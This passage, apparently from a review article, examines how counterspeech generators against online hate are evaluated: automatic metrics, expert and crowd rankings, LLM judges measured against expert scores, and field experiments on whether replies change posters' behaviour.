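| Effect | Assign replies at random to real readers or posters, and measure what they do | No reply, and one fixed message |

If a generator fails an early test, it can be trained further before experts spend time on it. But the early tests shouldn't be used to choose which replies the experts see, because filtering the replies would hide the generator's failures.

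In a July 2026 study, Cima and colleagues tested replies adapted to a conversation and its participants. For the human evaluation, they picked the 20 replies from each version that were most typical on their automatic measures. None of these 140 replies had a toxicity score above 0.5, but between 3% and 13% of all replies from the fine-tuned versions did, so the raters never saw the most toxic ones. A random sample would have avoided this.

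### Relevance and truth

The usual automatic measures of relevance are easy to satisfy. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to check whether a reply concerns the right target group, but a reply can pass just by repeating the group's name. Untuned FLAN-T5 scored highest, at 0.989, although it was one of the weaker systems on most other measures.

Word overlap with a human reply is no better as a test of truth. The false sentence "The Holocaust killed six thousand Jews" shares five of its six words with the true sentence "The Holocaust killed six million Jews", an overlap of 0.83. HiPPrO averaged 0.273 on the same kind of measure. Hengle and colleagues acknowledge that counterspeech models might write inaccurate statements, but neither they nor Kumar and colleagues measured how often this happens.

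A reply can also be on topic and harmless but fail to do its job. Cima and colleagues looked for two such failures. They called a reply degenerate if it was cut off, had fewer than ten tokens or copied at least eight words in a row from the toxic message. They called it unframed if nothing in it marked it as an intervention, such as telling the poster to do something or appealing to a norm. The table shows four of the seven versions of Llama 2 in the human evaluation:

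| Version | Toxic | Degenerate | Unframed | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, message only | 0% | 1% | 0% | 56 |
| No fine-tuning, with conversation and user history | 0% | 1% | 0% | 74 |
| Fine-tuned on counterspeech and Reddit | 13% | 27% | 81% | 19 |
| The same, with conversation and user history | 9% | 41% | 91% | 17 |

The second and fourth versions received the same information and differed only in their weights, so fine-tuning, not the extra context, caused the failures. A toxicity filter would have removed about a tenth of the fine-tuned replies and left most of the unframed ones.

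The unframed measure suits moderation messages better than counterspeech in general. "That is false, because refugees are people fleeing war or persecution" neither addresses the poster nor mentions a norm, so it would count as unframed, although it's a good informative reply. Cima and colleagues trace most of the problem to a dataset of arguments that rebut hate without addressing its author. Someone testing a generator with several intents should therefore set a separate standard for each, but copied text and unfinished sentences are failures under any intent.

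### What the two human evaluations found

Hengle et al. and Kumar et al. each had 35 experts in language processing and social science rank replies. The table shows how often the experts preferred the first system to the second. Both teams included examples in GPT-3.5's prompt.

| Criterion | CoARL over GPT-3.5 | HiPPrO over CoARL | HiPPrO over GPT-3.5 | HiPPrO over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense on its own | 58% | 96% | 89% | 91% |
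| Grammar and fluency | 56% | 98% | 87% | 85% |
| Addresses the post | 59% | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| Strength of argument | 62% | 97% | 90% | 89% |
| Follows the intent | 74% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The first column comes from Hengle and colleagues and the other three from Kumar and colleagues. The two evaluations contradict each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that CoARL beats GPT-3.5 equal the odds that HiPPrO beats GPT-3.5 divided by the odds that HiPPrO beats CoARL. For strength of argument, that is

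$$\frac{0.90/0.10}{0.97/0.03} \approx 0.28$$

This gives CoARL a 22% chance of beating GPT-3.5, but Hengle and colleagues' evaluators preferred CoARL 62% of the time. For the other three shared criteria, the implied chances are 12% to 33%, and the reported win rates are 56% to 59%. If only the classifiers had differed, the human preferences should have been about the same, so the human ratings support the suspicion that the second team tested a worse CoARL.

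Small samples also limit what these results can show. Kumar and colleagues evaluated 30 responses. Even if each gave an independent comparison, a win rate of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. The 35 raters made many more judgements, but of the same 30 texts. The sample was meant to be spread evenly over 20 combinations of intent and emotion, so most combinations had only one or two responses.

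Hengle and colleagues don't say how many replies they used. CoARL's 74% win rate for following intents would differ reliably from chance with fewer than 20 independent comparisons, but its 56% win rate for grammar would need about 270. The advantage in following intents is therefore much easier to believe.

Even with a large sample, it can be unclear what raters are responding to. When experts judged which output better followed the intent, they preferred the complete CoARL to the version without reinforcement learning in 68% of comparisons, although the classifier scored the two versions almost equally (0.944 and 0.946). The classifier may have missed a real difference, or the experts may have liked the complete system's arguments, which they preferred 81% of the time, and so rated it higher on everything else. A similar effect might explain why HiPPrO beat GPT-4 on grammar and fluency,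 which GPT-4 rarely gets wrong.

A blind labelling task avoids this for intent. The rater sees only the post and the reply, and chooses which of the four intents the reply has. Kumar and colleagues dropped intent from the criteria they adopted from Hengle and colleagues, so no human raters checked HiPPrO's best-known result.

### LLM judges

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and the experts have to read a lot of hate. *CSEval* (2025), the benchmark with expert scores for four qualities of a reply, was meant to make automatic judges more reliable. It contains 7,926 replies from five systems and 4,318 written by people. Its judge, Auto-CSEval, uses the experts' scores to refine the instructions for a language model. Its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of conventional metrics and other LLM judges, but the open-weight models in that study did much worse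 than GPT-4.

In November 2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* tested 12 open-weight models on CSEval's human-written replies. The models scored single replies and chose between two replies to the same post. For single scores, the study used a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger misses more heavily. The table gives the best result for each quality. The last column shows the highest agreement between OLMo 2 32B, one of the better judges, and any of the other 11 models when choosing between two replies.

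| Quality | Single scores, model and experts | Pairs, model and experts | Pairs, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.096 | 0.174 | 0.746 |
| Coherence | 0.191 | 0.245 | 0.764 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.106 | 0.159 | 0.565 |
| Suitableness | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.746 |

These results are low, even though each is the best of 36 for its quality. The study tried three kinds of prompt on every model, and neither examples nor a list of evaluation questions reliably helped. No model did better than random guessing on suitableness, or readiness to post, which is the judgement a developer would most like to automate.

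As the last column shows, using several LLM judges as a jury is risky because two models can usually agree on which reply is more suitable and both be wrong by the experts' standard.

The judges look better when measured by rank correlation than by kappa. One model's aggressiveness scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the experts' scores but a kappa of only 0.07. If experts give three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is perfect, but the model is wrong about every reply. Such a judge could help rank replies, but not decide which ones are good enough.

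Having a model score each reply separately and then comparing the scores sometimes works better than asking it which of two replies is better. With Qwen 2.5 72B, this raised agreement on coherence from 0.245 to 0.353. It didn't help consistently across models, partly because several gave every reply the same score.

Earlier work had found that an LLM judge can rank whole systems much as people do. This can be true even if the judge is poor on single replies. A judge that picks the better system's reply only 55% of the time has about a 99% chance of favouring that system over 500 independent comparisons. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a judge with a bias towards long replies will favour the wordier system however many comparisons it makes.

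The experts scored the human-written replies surprisingly low, giving 95% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. For suitableness, half got the lowest of three scores and only 11% got the highest. Either the experts were very strict or many of these replies are poor. If they are poor, similarity to a human reply is a bad target, and HiPPrO's rule that the human reply is always the better one is wrong. Because the scores are so bunched together, they are also a weak test of whether a judge can tell good replies from bad.

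The study tested only open models, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and the ones tested are well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer judge may agree better with experts, which a developer can check by having two experts and the judge score the same 200 replies. If the judge agrees with each expert about as well as they agree with each other, it's good enough for routine comparisons.

### Whether readers expect a reply to work

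Cima and colleagues' human evaluation was much larger than the other two. They registered their plan in advance and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One group of 2,444 people saw only a toxic message and a reply, while another group of 2,353 also saw the conversation and a summary of the user. Each person rated 14 replies, covering all seven versions of Llama 2, on a five-point scale.

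The version without fine-tuning that received both the conversation and the user's history did best. In the first group, its replies were rated significantly more adequate than those of the plain model, and more likely to persuade the poster to be civil. In the second group, only the version that received just the conversation showed a significant gain in persuading the poster. The four fine-tuned versions did worse than the plain model on nearly everything except sounding human.

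The automatic measures had ranked these versions very differently. Cima and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which for $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Seven versions make 21 pairs. The two groups of raters agreed on the order of 17 pairs and disagreed on 4 (tau = 0.62). The automatic ranking agreed with the second group on 6 pairs and disagreed on 15 (tau = −0.43). When the team used BERTScore for the automatic measures, the ranking agreed with the second group on 3 pairs and disagreed on 18 (tau = −0.71). A developer who chose a version by these measures would have picked one of those that people liked least.

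In the study, replies whose strongest emotion was anger were significantly less persuasive than others, while trust and anticipation did best. Joy also did rather badly, especially at steering the whole conversation back to civility. Joy is the most common emotion in HiPPrO's training data, and anger is one of the five emotions its users can request. So a system could become less persuasive by matching the requested emotion perfectly.

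The raters often disagreed. The toxic messages came from five political forums on Reddit and were mostly obscene or insulting. More importantly, the raters were guessing how somebody else would react, and nobody measured whether any poster became more civil.

### Whether posters behave differently

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a field experiment with 2,664 users who had posted hate on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers randomly assigned the users to five groups. Two groups received replies that a language model had written for their particular post, and two received fixed, generic messages. Within each pair, one group's messages appealed to empathy and the other's warned of consequences. The fifth group received no reply. To measure behaviour, the researchers checked whether users deleted the hateful post and how they wrote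 afterwards.

The generic warning reduced later hateful posting, but the tailored replies didn't help and may have made users more toxic. Cima and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to treat their own persuasiveness ratings as evidence of changed behaviour.

The experiment doesn't show that tailoring itself does harm. The tailored messages came from a model and the generic ones didn't, so they probably also differed in style and length. A reply that sounded like a machine might have annoyed users. To separate these explanations, one would also need tailored replies written by people and generic ones written by a model. The model also dates from 2024, and current models write more naturally.

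Human-written counterspeech has done better in at least one field experiment. *Empathy-based Counterspeech Can Reduce Racist Hate Speech in a Social Media Field Experiment* (2021) found that Twitter users who received empathetic replies to xenophobic posts were less likely to post hate over the next four weeks. Hickey and colleagues' matched comparison on Reddit found only a small effect on whether newcomers stayed in a hateful forum. Chung and colleagues reviewed the older evidence and concluded that results depend heavily on who speaks, whom the hate targets, which strategy the reply uses and what the researchers measure. Some studies found less hate afterwards and more confident bystanders and targets, while others found more hate.

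None of these experiments tested the kind of control that CoARL and HiPPrO offer. To test it, researchers would need to use one generator, randomly assign each hateful poster to receive an informative, questioning, denouncing or positive reply or no reply, and compare what the posters write in the following weeks. The same test could show whether the civility predicted for outcome-trained systems, such as Hong and colleagues', appears in real conversations.

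Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of posters would normally post hate again within a month, and a good reply lowers this to 17%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power takes about 2,600 people per group, or 13,000 in total for four intents and a group that gets no replies. Comparing one intent with another would take more people, because the differences are likely to be smaller. Bär and colleagues' experiment had roughly 530 people per group if the groups were equal, so it could miss an effect of this size.

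Bystanders and members of the targeted group also read replies, and they may react differently from the hateful poster. An experiment could use a copy of a discussion to show different readers the same hateful post with different replies, then measure their views and whether they would join in. This would be cheaper and less intrusive than replying to thousands of strangers. It could also include a fixed message such as Bär and colleagues' generic warning, which costs almost nothing to send and has already done better than replies from a language model.
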